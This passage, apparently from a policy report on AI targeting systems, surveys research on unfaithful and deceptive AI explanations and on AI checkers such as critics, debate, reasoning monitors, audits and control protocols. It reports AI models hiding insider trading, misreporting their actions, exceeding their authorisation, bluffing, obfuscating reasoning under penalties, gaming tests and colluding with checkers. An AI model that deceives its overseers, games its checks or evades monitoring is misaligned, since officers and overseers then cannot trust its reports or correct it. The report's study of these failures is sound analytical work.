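The model then gives the traffic reason 67 per cent of the time after one round, 80 per cent after two and 97 per cent after five. Real training methods are more complicated and usually keep the model close to where it started, but they shift it in the same direction. The model still copies last week's list, because nobody scored how it made the ranking.

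Shi and colleagues attribute unfaithful chains of thought to training that rewarded plausible explanations over accurate ones. A model trained this way can mislead an officer without having a goal or any idea of what the officer believes. The training does the most damage when the true reason for a decision sounds bad, which is when the officer most needs to hear it.

Penalties have a similar effect. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the model stopped stating them but continued to misbehave. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a sceptical review from the UK's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) summarise this as evidence that models had learned to "obfuscate". The result doesn't prove that the model meant to hide anything, since it may simply have learned to write fewer of the sentences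 that lowered its score. But a defence ministry that trained a model until its reasoning contained nothing objectionable could remove the warning signs without fixing the misbehaviour.

### Telling the causes apart

When an explanation omits a known influence, the computation that produced the explanation may never have used that influence, or may have used it without naming it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that these two cases look identical from outside. Reading more transcripts therefore won't show which one caused the omission.

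Counting false statements isn't enough to show deception either. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine will trade and then deny having done so. This looks like deceit, but the denial has no connection to the trade.

He therefore compares two kinds of false statement. A model that made an illegal trade can falsely deny it, and a model that made no trade can falsely admit to one, but only the denial protects a gain. A model that makes both errors equally often is merely unreliable, but if false denials are far more common, the benefit of misleading someone may be influencing its answers. He also examines the model's scores for each possible answer, because software that picks words partly at random will sometimes output a false answer even when the true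 one scored much higher.

Testers could try something similar with the warehouse. The officer's instructions would rule out sites carried over from an earlier list in half the runs and allow them in the other half. If the model cited traffic much more often when the true reason would get the warehouse rejected, the incentive would be part of the cause. That still wouldn't prove strategic deception, because a model trained on approval may have learned to avoid reasons that readers dislike. A third set of runs could keep the officer's dislike of old lists but tell the model that the current list was already final, so a false reason would gain nothing.

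| Cause | What testers could change | What they would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | What the model stands to gain from the answer | False reasons stay about as common |
| Training on approval | Compare the model before and after that training | False reasons increase, mostly where the true one sounds bad |
| Strategic deception | The gain from a false belief, and what the reader already knows | False reasons follow the gain |
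| Manipulation | Remove the supplier's instructions or the suspect document, or use a copy of the model from before the supplier's training | The false reason disappears |

A single answer can have more than one cause, so real results would be less tidy than this. Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models had mixed results. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism that would make it deceit, but in other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer.

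Evidence from inside the network could help detect deception. *Rift* (2026) had two small models play a bluffing game in which they had to invent a lie and make a user believe it. One lied on 24 of 35 facts that it knew, and the other lied on 11. A measure of internal activity was higher for every lie than for the truthful answer to the same question. That might help distinguish a deliberate lie from a confabulation, in which the model may have no true account to give. But the researchers told the models to deceive, and a trivia question has a known answer, whereas "why did you rank this third?" often doesn't.

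### The trading experiments

In the best-known experiment on strategic deception, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The model received messages saying that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, along with an insider tip from a colleague. It traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, and in roughly nine out of ten of those it hid the real reason from its manager. In one case it stated in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using inside information and would write something that didn't raise suspicion.

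Nobody had told GPT-4 to lie, but Shkolnikov notes that the prompt supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, and that how often the model made the illegal trade varied greatly with how the instructions described its job. Scheurer and colleagues presented their result, which came from a single scenario, as proof that the behaviour could occur, and drew no conclusion about how likely it was in practice.

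Later researchers have reused the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reproduces a run by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its private reasoning recommended leaving the tip out of the report and presenting the trade as an opportunity "discovered through additional analysis". When the manager asked about the trade, the model attributed the profit to luck. A targeting model that did this would invent provenance by citing analysis in its report that never took place.

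In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI on training models not to behave this way. They counted *covert actions*, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task, across many different test scenarios. Training reduced the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that do not look like tests. Both rates come from scenarios built to provoke the behaviour, so neither predicts how often it would happen in ordinary work.

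### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, having planned to release it in October. The model had shown more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

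Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model misreported to testers which actions it had and hadn't taken. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. None of these accounts gives a rate or a transcript, and OpenAI has yet to find the cause. A model rewarded for finishing could learn to describe unfinished work as finished without any plan to mislead. Astra could also have misreported its actions because an honest report would have led someone to stop it.

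OpenAI intends to look for the root cause and then use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This could work fairly well for reports of actions, because software can log every file a model opens and every command it runs, then compare the log with the report. There is no comparable log of the reasons for a ranking.

### Bluffing in a nuclear crisis

In the trading experiments, the false reports went to a simulated human manager. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set models against one another, so each model's statements went to another AI. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's move. It then declared an intended action, chose its actual action, which could differ, and wrote a private rationale.

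The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to strategic nuclear war, and each had a number that the models couldn't see. Payne counted an action as matching the declared signal if their numbers were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched its signal | Harsher than its signal | Milder than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
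| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

Payne describes Claude's pattern as cunning. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had signalled. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Passages like this show that models can write plans that depend on what a rival believes.

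The numbers are weaker evidence. When Gemini's actions didn't match its signals, they were harsher almost as often as milder, much as they would be if it were just inconsistent. The scoring may also exaggerate Claude's pattern. Under the 50-point rule, a model that signalled border incursions (50 points) and launched an all-out conventional war (100) would count as honest. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so going a single step beyond the signal would usually count as a mismatch.

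Payne's most dramatic example has a similar problem. In one game, after building up a record of restraint over 18 turns, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but the simulation's random accident rule raised the strike to 1,000, the maximum. GPT-5.2 bluffed more clearly on the previous turn, when it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional assault.

It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. One passage in Payne's appendices describes signals as communication within a turn, but in the detailed account of a turn, rivals saw a signal only afterwards, alongside the action taken. If so, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but couldn't mislead anyone about the move it accompanied. Each model wrote its private rationale in the same response as its decision, so the rationale is not a direct record of the model's reasons and could be unfaithful to them.

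Bluffing was a permitted move against an enemy, and some commanders might want a model that does it well. The games don't show that a model would mislead its own side, but they do give a reason to test honesty under time pressure. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, and its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900. There were only 21 games, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too. Still, a model that tested as honest with unlimited time might behave differently when told that a strike window closes in four minutes.

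### Deceit or role-play?

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe thrilled her trainers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers may similarly be prompting misconduct when they write elaborate stories in which it is the obvious next step.

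In one widely reported experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after finding evidence of an affair in his emails. The researchers acknowledged that their scenario put the model under strong pressure and blocked other ways of reaching its goal. In another well-known case, GPT-4 is said to have hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

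They also argue that a model's behavior often seems menacing because of the story around it. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between them. When the conflicting instructions are about finishing a task and shutting down, the same wavering is taken as evidence that AI resists human control. Words such as "willing", "pretending" and "intent" make this worse. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster isn't evidence that the actor wants to hurt people, and a language model can play almost any role. Before calling something deception, Summerfield and colleagues want evidence that the system represented the facts accurately while stating something false.

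They don't claim that scheming is impossible. They want control conditions and measured rates, which are reasonable to ask of anyone selling a model to an armed force. But their comparison with role-play is less reassuring in a headquarters than in a laboratory. A military assistant's job may well have many of the features that made the trading experiment look contrived. The assistant may be told to act as a staff officer, given a mission and a deadline, and made to report to someone who can refuse its recommendations.

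Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that misbehaves only when instructed to is less worrying, because people can instruct it to do something else. But military instructions can conflict. A model told to produce 1,000 targets by morning and to report every doubt about them may drop one instruction to follow the other, and the officer may not learn which one it dropped.

### Misled whatever the cause

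If an officer approves a strike on the warehouse because of the traffic, they are wrong about why the model recommended it, whether the model lied, confabulated or repeated what a supplier told it to write. Shi and colleagues therefore define deception by its effect, as outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs, and leave aside whether models have intentions. Shkolnikov objects to loose claims about intent but agrees that behaviour can do harm without it, noting that even old poker-playing computers cost gamblers money.

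An officer with a few minutes to decide probably doesn't need to know why an explanation is false. The people who test and repair the system do, partly because the cause affects where false explanations will appear. Suppose inspectors check 100 explanations chosen at random. If a model confabulates in 10 per cent of cases, they will find about ten false explanations. If it misleads only in the 1 per cent of cases where the truth would stop a strike, there is a 37 per cent chance that they will find none. An enemy's manipulation might affect only the two or three sites that the enemy cares about. Inspectors looking for either problem would do better to pick cases where a false explanation would benefit somebody or serve the system's own objective.

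They would also need to look for more than false statements. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and found that all of them tested for made-up content, but only nine tested for omissions and three touched on true statements that mislead. Traffic at the warehouse had in fact tripled, and the clinic did have the vehicles, wall and antenna, so a model could give both explanations and still score perfectly on a test for made-up facts.

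## Can one AI system check another's explanation?

After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added a tool to Maven meant to catch the kind of error that led to the strike. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it caught, how many it missed or how many sound targets it flagged. Paro and Yirak report in *Palantalk*, a newsletter critical of Palantir, that the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's similar account of the Minab inquiry inaccurate.

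The US military already had software that could have helped. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people review planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they commonly send the target to computer-vision software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The military experts he spoke to did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison at Minab. A tool that checks every target would not depend on someone becoming suspicious first.

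By this description, though, the new tool tests whether a target is valid, not whether Maven's explanation for recommending it is true.

### The conclusion, the argument and the account

A *checker* is an AI system that examines another system's output or explanation for errors. In the earlier clinic example, a system marked the clinic as a military site because of an old barracks entry, while a language model cited vehicles, a wall and an antenna. A checker could look for three faults in this case.

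| What it checks | What it needs | What it could find at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion: is the building military? | Evidence from outside the original file | A business listing or a recent photograph of a clinic |
| The argument: do the reasons support the conclusion? | The explanation, and knowledge of what such buildings look like | Clinics also have vehicles, walls and antennas |
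| The account: did these reasons produce the mark? | A way to rerun or inspect the first system | The mark survives without the vehicles and disappears without the barracks entry |

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. If the building were still a barracks, the system's conclusion would be right even though its explanation was false. This would do the officer no harm that day, but the same system would go on to mark other buildings based on other old entries.

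Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Other reports describe a smaller role for Claude. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Sankar as saying in October that the replacement had already happened. Whichever model drafts such a justification, a checker could find its legal reasoning sound without learning anything about why the software picked the target.

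Most research on AI checkers concerns conclusions and arguments, because researchers can score those against a known answer. Nearly all of it uses civilian material.

### Training a critic

The simplest kind of checker is a *critic*, a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI, in which a model was trained both to summarise texts and to criticise such summaries. Reviewers found about 50 per cent more flaws when they could see the model's criticisms than when they could not. The criticisms also helped them find the intended flaw 50 per cent more often in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

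The method assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. This is true of a criticism such as "the barracks entry is eight years old and nobody has confirmed it", which an officer can verify in a minute, but less true of "the traffic looks more like patients than soldiers".

The 2022 experiment also found a weakness that matters for anyone who relies on written criticism. Besides asking the model for a flaw, Saunders and colleagues calculated how likely it thought a flaw was, from the probabilities it gave to answering "yes" and "no":

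flaw score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

They found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between detecting flaws and describing them. A checker might therefore give a recommendation a flaw score of 0.9 and still write nothing useful about the flaw. A force could save both the score and the text, but a reviewer would struggle to tell whether a high score was justified if it came without a reason.

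Training a critic on errors that people already know about improves it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code, and tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained the critic, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that the second model would score highly.

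Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80 per cent on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think it must be possible to find people who would beat the model, and they attribute most of the gap to short reviews, limited specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

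CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more false ones, so the researchers generated 28 critiques per answer and chose among them with a formula that rewarded both quality and the number of objections. Raising the reward for objections made the critic more thorough but less accurate. Someone on a targeting staff would have to choose that setting, which means deciding how many sound targets to delay to catch one more bad one.

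Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The people started from the critic's comments, often deleting some and less often adding their own. If targeting officers worked the same way, they would remove false alarms but probably add little where the critic had flagged nothing.

An armed force could train a critic on its own old files by swapping a recent satellite image for an older one, or deleting a note about a new gate. It would know what was wrong with each file, but the critic would train only on errors that staff had thought of. The natural bugs used by McAleese and colleagues had a different limitation, since a person had already spotted every one. More encouragingly, CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless, and most of that data was not code.

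CriticGPT was built on GPT-4, and today's models would presumably do much better. So would the models they have to check.

### Arguing before a weaker judge

A critic gives its critique once and gets no reply. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems instead argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater gains what the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge only needs to understand the point that finally decides the debate, not the whole subject.

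Suppose one debater argues that the building is military and cites the antenna. The other replies that the antenna is a television aerial and points to a sign over the door. The first debater must explain the sign or lose. The officer then examines the sign, which takes seconds, instead of a file, which takes an hour.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale, using a program as the judge that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59 per cent of the time with randomly chosen pixels, and 89 per cent of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing them.

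Khan and colleagues reported the best-known results on debate between language models in 2024. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, but the judge could see which of their quotations came from the text. After a debate, language-model judges answered 76 per cent of questions correctly and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without one. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate consistently worked better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or a wrong answer. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

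A targeting staff would normally be in the more favourable position, because a debater could read thousands of pages that the officer hasn't. But as McAleese and colleagues point out, most debate experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories, and a story is always right about its own events. A target file can be wrong about its target. If both debaters had only the American record of the Minab site, each could have quoted it accurately and the judge would have confirmed the quotations, even though the entry was years out of date.

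### Making an argument easy to check

Developers can also train the first system to write arguments that a checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small *verifier* to judge whether a solution was right, and a larger *prover* to write solutions. In some runs the prover had to be "helpful" and was rewarded for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions, and in others it had to be "sneaky" and was rewarded for getting the verifier to accept wrong ones. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

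The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check in limited time. The sneaky prover, however, became better at fooling people. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking them as they did checking less heavily optimised ones. The model trained to be easy to check gained less accuracy, though, so a buyer would have to accept some wrong answers in exchange for being able to recognise them.

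This training rewards an argument that leads a verifier to the right conclusion, whether or not the argument shows how the prover reached it. The prover could therefore solve the problem one way and write out another. The clinic's false explanation might become easier to read without becoming more faithful.

### Reading the notes

A *reasoning monitor* reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything that looks wrong. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only actions and outputs. A weaker model could supervise a stronger one because the stronger one had often written down what it was about to do.

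This kind of check comes closer to testing the account. If a model's explanation to an officer attributes a warehouse's third-place ranking to traffic, but its chain of thought mentions only last week's list, a monitor can spot the mismatch in seconds. The monitor can't detect the mismatch if the chain of thought also leaves out the list. GPT-5.6 Sol had this problem in 2026, when OpenAI used it to read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which was often very short. A monitor should therefore report when there was too little reasoning to judge, rather than pass the explanation.

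Developers also need to keep the monitor's judgments out of the model's training, or the model may learn to write reasoning that passes the monitor's check, as Baker and colleagues' experiment with penalties showed.

### Labelling the parts and auditing the whole

A checker needs access to the first system's computation to test an explanation without trusting the model's text. The clinic test is the simplest such check, in which software removes an input and runs the first system again. This works if the checker can guess which input to remove. Researchers look inside the network to find influences that nobody has guessed, and they increasingly use AI to do this.

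In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the individual units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first saw passages of text with a unit's level of activity marked on each word, and wrote a label such as "words about vehicles". Then a fresh run of GPT-4, given only the label and some new text, predicted the activity on each word. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity:

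score = correlation(predicted activity, actual activity)

A label that sounds convincing but predicts badly gets a low score on this test, whereas human raters reward plausibility. Suppose the label is "military vehicles" but the unit also responds to ambulances. The predictions will be wrong on every text about ambulances, and these errors will show a reviewer that the classifier has a unit that responds to both, which is important to know.

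Most labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 units had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and they found little evidence that the units had the causal effects their labels implied. In newer work, researchers label features instead of single units, but there are far more features to label. At one minute each, a person would need about 250 working years to label the 30 million features that Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, so software is the only practical way to label them all. Even a high score shows only that a label predicts when a feature is active.

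An *audit* examines the whole model for goals its users don't know about. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scores models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told this. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

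An armed force that rents a commercial model is likely to have the same access as the fourth team. It could negotiate for more access in the contract, but the supplier may refuse to hand over its training data, even on a classified network.

Anthropic then built AI agents to carry out such audits. In July 2025 it reported that a single agent identified the cause of the strange behaviour in 13 per cent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. That October it released Petri, a tool that automates a broader kind of test. One model plays the user and simulates the surrounding software, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation. A force could use such a tool to test a targeting assistant overnight in hundreds of invented crises, including some in which a colonel has already given an opinion. Its officers would then have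 to decide how far to trust the model that simulates the crises and the model that scores the responses.

### A thousand recommendations

Critics and monitors may prove less useful on a full day's list of recommendations than they sound when described one case at a time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound recommendations, it raises 65 flags, of which 16 are right, and misses 4 errors.

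Most of the flags are false because errors are rare. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the checker's catch rate and *f* the rate at which it flags sound ones, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or about a quarter.

The 80 per cent catch rate may come from a test on planted errors or on another system's mistakes. The checker may do worse on the targeting system's own mistakes because it tends to make the same ones, a problem known as *correlated errors*. Suppose this cuts its catch rate to 30 per cent.

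| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 16 | 6 |
| Sound recommendations flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Total flags | 65 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 11% |
| Errors missed | 4 | 14 |
| Hours to resolve the flags, at 30 minutes each | 32.5 | 27.5 |

The worse checker raises fewer flags and takes less staff time, so a commander who saw only those two figures might prefer it.

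Even so, the better checker would save a great deal of work. Reviewing all 1,000 recommendations for half an hour each would take 500 hours, and the 20 reviewers in the earlier example have only 240 between them in a 12-hour day. With the checker, they could spend half an hour on each of the 65 flagged recommendations, or 32.5 hours in total. That would leave about 13 minutes for each of the 935 that the checker passed, only slightly less than the 14.4 minutes per target they had without it.

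At 5,000 recommendations a day with the same error rates, the checker would raise 325 flags. Resolving them would take 162.5 hours and leave one minute for each recommendation that passed. A flag could take far longer than half an hour if settling it required waiting for a new satellite image. If the planners won't postpone the strike until the image arrives, it will go ahead as planned even though the checker found the problem.

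All of this assumes reviewers resolve every flag correctly. If they dismiss a quarter of the valid flags, another 4 wrong targets stay on the list.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

How likely is it that two models share their mistakes? A common measure, *error consistency*, starts with how often two models are both right or both wrong, and subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, for a total of 82. The measure is

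*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two models in fact agree in this sense on 91 per cent of questions. Then *k* is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Both models are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a site is military, a checker that simply answered the question again would catch 45 per cent of the errors, compared with 90 per cent if the two models' errors were unrelated.

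Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure to count two models as similar only if they favour the same wrong answer, and to account for each model's confidence. They had nine language models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

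Better models might both deserve higher marks and resemble the judges more, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The link between similarity and marks weakened but remained for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. It also held for models outside each judge's own family, so buying the checker from a different company would not be enough to remove it.

They then compared 130 models, matching each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this overlap, and a different network design did not seem to reduce it much. This is a concern for armed forces, which will rely more on AI checkers as the remaining errors become too subtle for people to find.

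Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and found a correlation without showing that similarity causes lenient judging. It also tested openly available models from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may differ in the models that militaries now buy. Nobody has published the same measurement for targeting errors.

A force could still use the idea when it picks a checker. Suppose one candidate is right 95 per cent of the time but shares 70 per cent of the targeting system's errors, and another is right only 85 per cent of the time but errs independently. In the example with 20 errors, the more accurate candidate would catch 6 and the less accurate one 17. The less accurate one would also flag 147 sound recommendations, which would take about 74 hours to review at half an hour each. Whether catching the extra errors justifies that time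 depends on how many reviewers the force has and what the targets are.

Differences in training don't help if both systems use the same record. Two completely different models given only the barracks entry will both classify the clinic as a barracks. The checker needs other evidence, such as the analyst's 2019 note about Minab or public sources. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, and thinks an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Palantir's tool could catch a similar case if it can search sources like these. If it checks only what Maven already holds, it may find contradictions within the file, but it could pass a consistent file that is years out of date.

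### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest or mistaken system can also defeat a checker by writing a long argument in which every step looks reasonable. Researchers who ran practice debates between people around 2020 found that the honest debater could be sure such an argument was wrong somewhere but be unable to say where. If one of an argument's 50 steps is false, a judge who has time to examine five chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

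One reply is that a checker can doubt a conclusion without finding the flaw. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 37 per cent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed this idea in 2025. In their version of debate, one system breaks its argument into claims and the other assigns a probability to each. They proved that an honest system can win without doing vastly more computation than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change its conclusion. This result is theoretical, and arguments about real buildings may not be stable.

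As a cruder defence, staff officers can refuse any recommendation whose justification is too long to check in the time available, and ask for one that rests on a few facts. They will lose some good targets this way, because some true conclusions need long arguments. For fixed sites that have been on a list for years, refusing usually only causes a delay.

### Collusion

Two AI systems could also cooperate against the people relying on them. A checker that was a copy of the targeting model might recognise the model's reasoning and let it pass. If developers train the two together and reward both when a recommendation goes through, they may learn to agree without any secret plan.

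Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this problem in 2023, assuming that the stronger model would deliberately try to get bad work past its overseers. They suggested monitoring it with either a weaker but more trusted model or a copy of the strong model. To test the copy, people slip known bad outputs into the material it reviews. If it approves them, people know it isn't doing its job. The copy can avoid being caught only if it can tell the planted outputs from the real ones, so the planted ones have to look like ordinary work.

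For a defence ministry, the more immediate worry may be that the people who build a system and the people who build its checker share an interest. Palantir reportedly wrote the tool that looks for errors in targets on its own platform. The company may have good reason to make the tool work well, but it also decides what counts as an inconsistency, and the same instructions or design assumptions could affect both the platform and the tool. To test the tool, a ministry could have another organisation write the planted errors and keep the results.

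### Who checks the checker?

If an AI system needs checking because people can't follow it, the checker seems to need a checker too, and so on without end. Adding more AI reviewers does not solve this problem. Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss 4 per cent if their misses are unrelated, or fewer than one of the 20 wrong recommendations. But if they miss the same errors, the second checker only adds more false flags.

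The series can end, however, in evidence that people can check themselves. If a critic flags a barracks entry as eight years old, an officer can look at the entry. An engineer can test a checker's report that the vehicles did not affect the mark by removing the vehicles and rerunning the system. People therefore need to place little trust in a checker that has to support its findings with a date, a log entry or a repeatable test.

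This works for the flags a checker raises but not for the errors it misses, since those leave nothing to look up. For missed errors, people need to know how often the checker has caught errors in tests. If a force plants 20 errors and the checker catches 16, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58 and 92 per cent. With 200 planted errors and 160 caught, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent. Neither test measures how well the checker catches kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

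To look for errors that the checker missed, reviewers can take a random sample of the recommendations it passed and examine them thoroughly, using other sources. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would contain at least one missed error 36 per cent of the time if the checker had missed 4 errors, and 79 per cent of the time if it had missed 14. Fifty hours of work would give a useful but uncertain warning of correlated errors, and the evidence would improve if the force repeated the exercise. The reviewers must not start from the checker's comments, because they may then overlook the same errors.

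### Seconds, minutes and days

How long each check takes depends on whether a person has to act on the result. The estimates here are rough because no armed force has published its own.

| Time available | Checks that could fit | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Fixed rules about dates and missing fields; a monitor that compares the explanation with logs and the chain of thought | Nobody has time to resolve a flag, so the software must either hold the recommendation or let it through |
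| Minutes | A critic's objections, read by a reviewer; a short debate; reruns with suspect inputs removed | Reviewers can handle only so many flags |
| Days | Comparison with new imagery and outside sources; planted errors; samples of passed recommendations; audits and feature labelling | Access to the model, and whether anyone acts on the results |

In air defence, most checking has to happen before an operator switches the system on. When the target is a building, wrongly delaying a strike is often safer than wrongly carrying it out. Simple software, without a language model, could delay a strike on any fixed target whose latest imagery is more than a year old until a person has looked at a new image. Someone outside the strike's chain of command would have to approve exceptions. Otherwise, senior commanders could bypass the rule, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings at Minab.

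## Do explanations help people decide well under time pressure?

A checker's flag or a line about provenance helps only if it changes what the operator does. Researchers have tested the effect of explanations by giving people AI advice, with or without an explanation, and counting their mistakes. Nearly all of the subjects were civilians, and many were online workers paid a few dollars to solve puzzles.

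### Two ways to be wrong

In 2003 two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in the system's automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In that case, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew rejected the ship's Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian and trusted their own judgement instead.

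The Patriot crews over-relied on their system. The Vincennes crew showed *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A good explanation should make people accept correct advice more often and reject wrong advice more often, without taking more time than they have. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are correct, *A* the rate at which people accept correct ones and *W* the rate at which they accept wrong ones, then

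share of right decisions = *qA* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*)

Suppose officers review 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and explanations raise *A* from 0.8 to 0.9 and *W* from 0.4 to 0.6.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
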